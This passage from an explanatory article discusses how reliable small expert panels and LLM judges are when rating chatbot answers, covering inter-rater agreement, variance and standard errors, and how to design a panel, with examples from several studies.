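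Researchers can also add a model to the panel and see whether agreement falls. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) used this test with three experts, who answered questions about each of 24 papers on a virus and breast cancer. Adding GPT-5's answers did not significantly lower agreement, whereas two Gemini models too readily accepted evidence that the virus causes cancer. However, the experts' alpha on multiple-choice questions was only 0.34, so a new member could disagree with them quite often without noticeably lowering agreement. The researchers note that at least two of the three experts agreed on 92% of these questions, but at least two must agree on any question with only two options.

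Opinions from several LLM judges are less independent than opinions from several people. In the peer-review study, two criticisms of the same paper made the same point about 21% of the time when they came from different AI reviewers, compared with 3% when they came from different human reviewers. A second model may therefore also miss the same problems as the first.

LLM judges may be more useful for rankings than for absolute scores. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), four models ranked chatbots consistently on reasoning but used the scale differently. They were less reliable on emotional qualities, safety and relevance, some of which human experts also disagree about.

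### What three raters can estimate

Suppose *m* people each rate the same *n* chatbot answers, and a researcher wants to estimate the average score. The estimate is uncertain because another set of answers might have been better or worse, and another set of raters might have been stricter or more lenient. Raters also respond differently to particular answers, which adds to the uncertainty.

variance of the average = item variance / *n* + rater variance / *m* + residual variance / (*n* × *m*)

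The standard error is the square root of this. The table assumes standard deviations of 0.3 for items, 0.1 for raters and 0.4 for the residual, which covers raters' reactions to particular answers.

| Items | Raters | Total ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 0.036 |

Having the same three people rate ten times as many items reduces the standard error by only 14%, while having ten times as many people rate the same items nearly halves it. With three people, the standard error cannot fall below 0.058 (0.1 / √3), however many items they rate.

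The assumed values are realistic. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variance in physicians' yes-or-no judgements to a residual, but that residual combines disagreement about a case with real differences between cases. Using the 22.5% disagreement rate to separate the two approximately gives standard deviations of about 0.26 for items, 0.07 for raters and 0.33 for the remaining residual.

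Differences between raters can be much larger on a five-point scale. The three psychiatrists' average scores were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. These differences alone give a standard error of about 0.17, despite the 360 answers. With only three raters, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean instead of the usual 1.96. The average score from a large group of similar psychiatrists could therefore be up to about 0.7 points higher or lower than this panel's.

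Small panels are better at comparing systems than at giving absolute scores, because each rater's strictness cancels out when the same people judge both systems. Differences in how strongly raters prefer one system over the other still matter. Three experts who all see a large gap provide good evidence, but a small gap could disappear with three different experts.

A small panel can also miss an opinion. If one expert in five would object to a certain kind of answer, there is a 51% chance that no one on a panel of three would object.

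Scores for individual texts need more raters too. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 15 experts rated the empathy of simulated counselling sessions. The ICC was 0.20 for one expert and an estimated 0.79 for the average of all 15. By the same calculation, it would be only 0.43 for the average of three.

### Designing a panel

A researcher who can afford 300 ratings can give each person different items. If three people each rate the same 100 items, the standard error is 0.069. If 30 people each rate ten different items, it falls to 0.034, but the researcher can't measure agreement because no item has more than one rating. A compromise is to use 240 items and have two people judge 60 of them, which gives a standard error of about 0.036. Kim and colleagues similarly had a second scientist judge about a third of their papers. The main drawback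 is having to find and train 30 experts instead of three.

Experts should rate the items alone before they discuss them. As the English teachers' meetings showed, discussion can reveal mistakes and gaps in the instructions. But one person may persuade the others, and the formula doesn't apply to the revised scores if they aren't independent. The researcher can keep both sets of scores, using the original ones to measure agreement and the discussion to improve the instructions. Testing the new instructions on new texts would then show whether they work for cases the experts haven't discussed.

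Reporting each expert's scores separately can help explain low overall agreement. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients for realism in 41 scenarios, and Fleiss' kappa was −0.06. One of them, a specialist in digestive diseases, had called the two patients comparable in 22 scenarios, mostly outside that specialty. The other choices strongly favoured one simulator, which also lowered kappa. Agreement was much higher in the 19 scenarios where the specialist had chosen a side. Removing the undecided answers was bound to raise agreement somewhat, but the separate results show that the specialist had mostly abstained rather than preferred the other simulator.

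The choice of experts also limits what a researcher can claim. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and approaches, so each approach had only one representative. Psychiatrist C, who emphasised cultural context, was the strictest rater, but we can't tell from one person whether other psychiatrists with that approach are equally strict. The panel is good evidence that qualified psychiatrists can disagree this much about the same answers, but not of how common such disagreement is in the profession.
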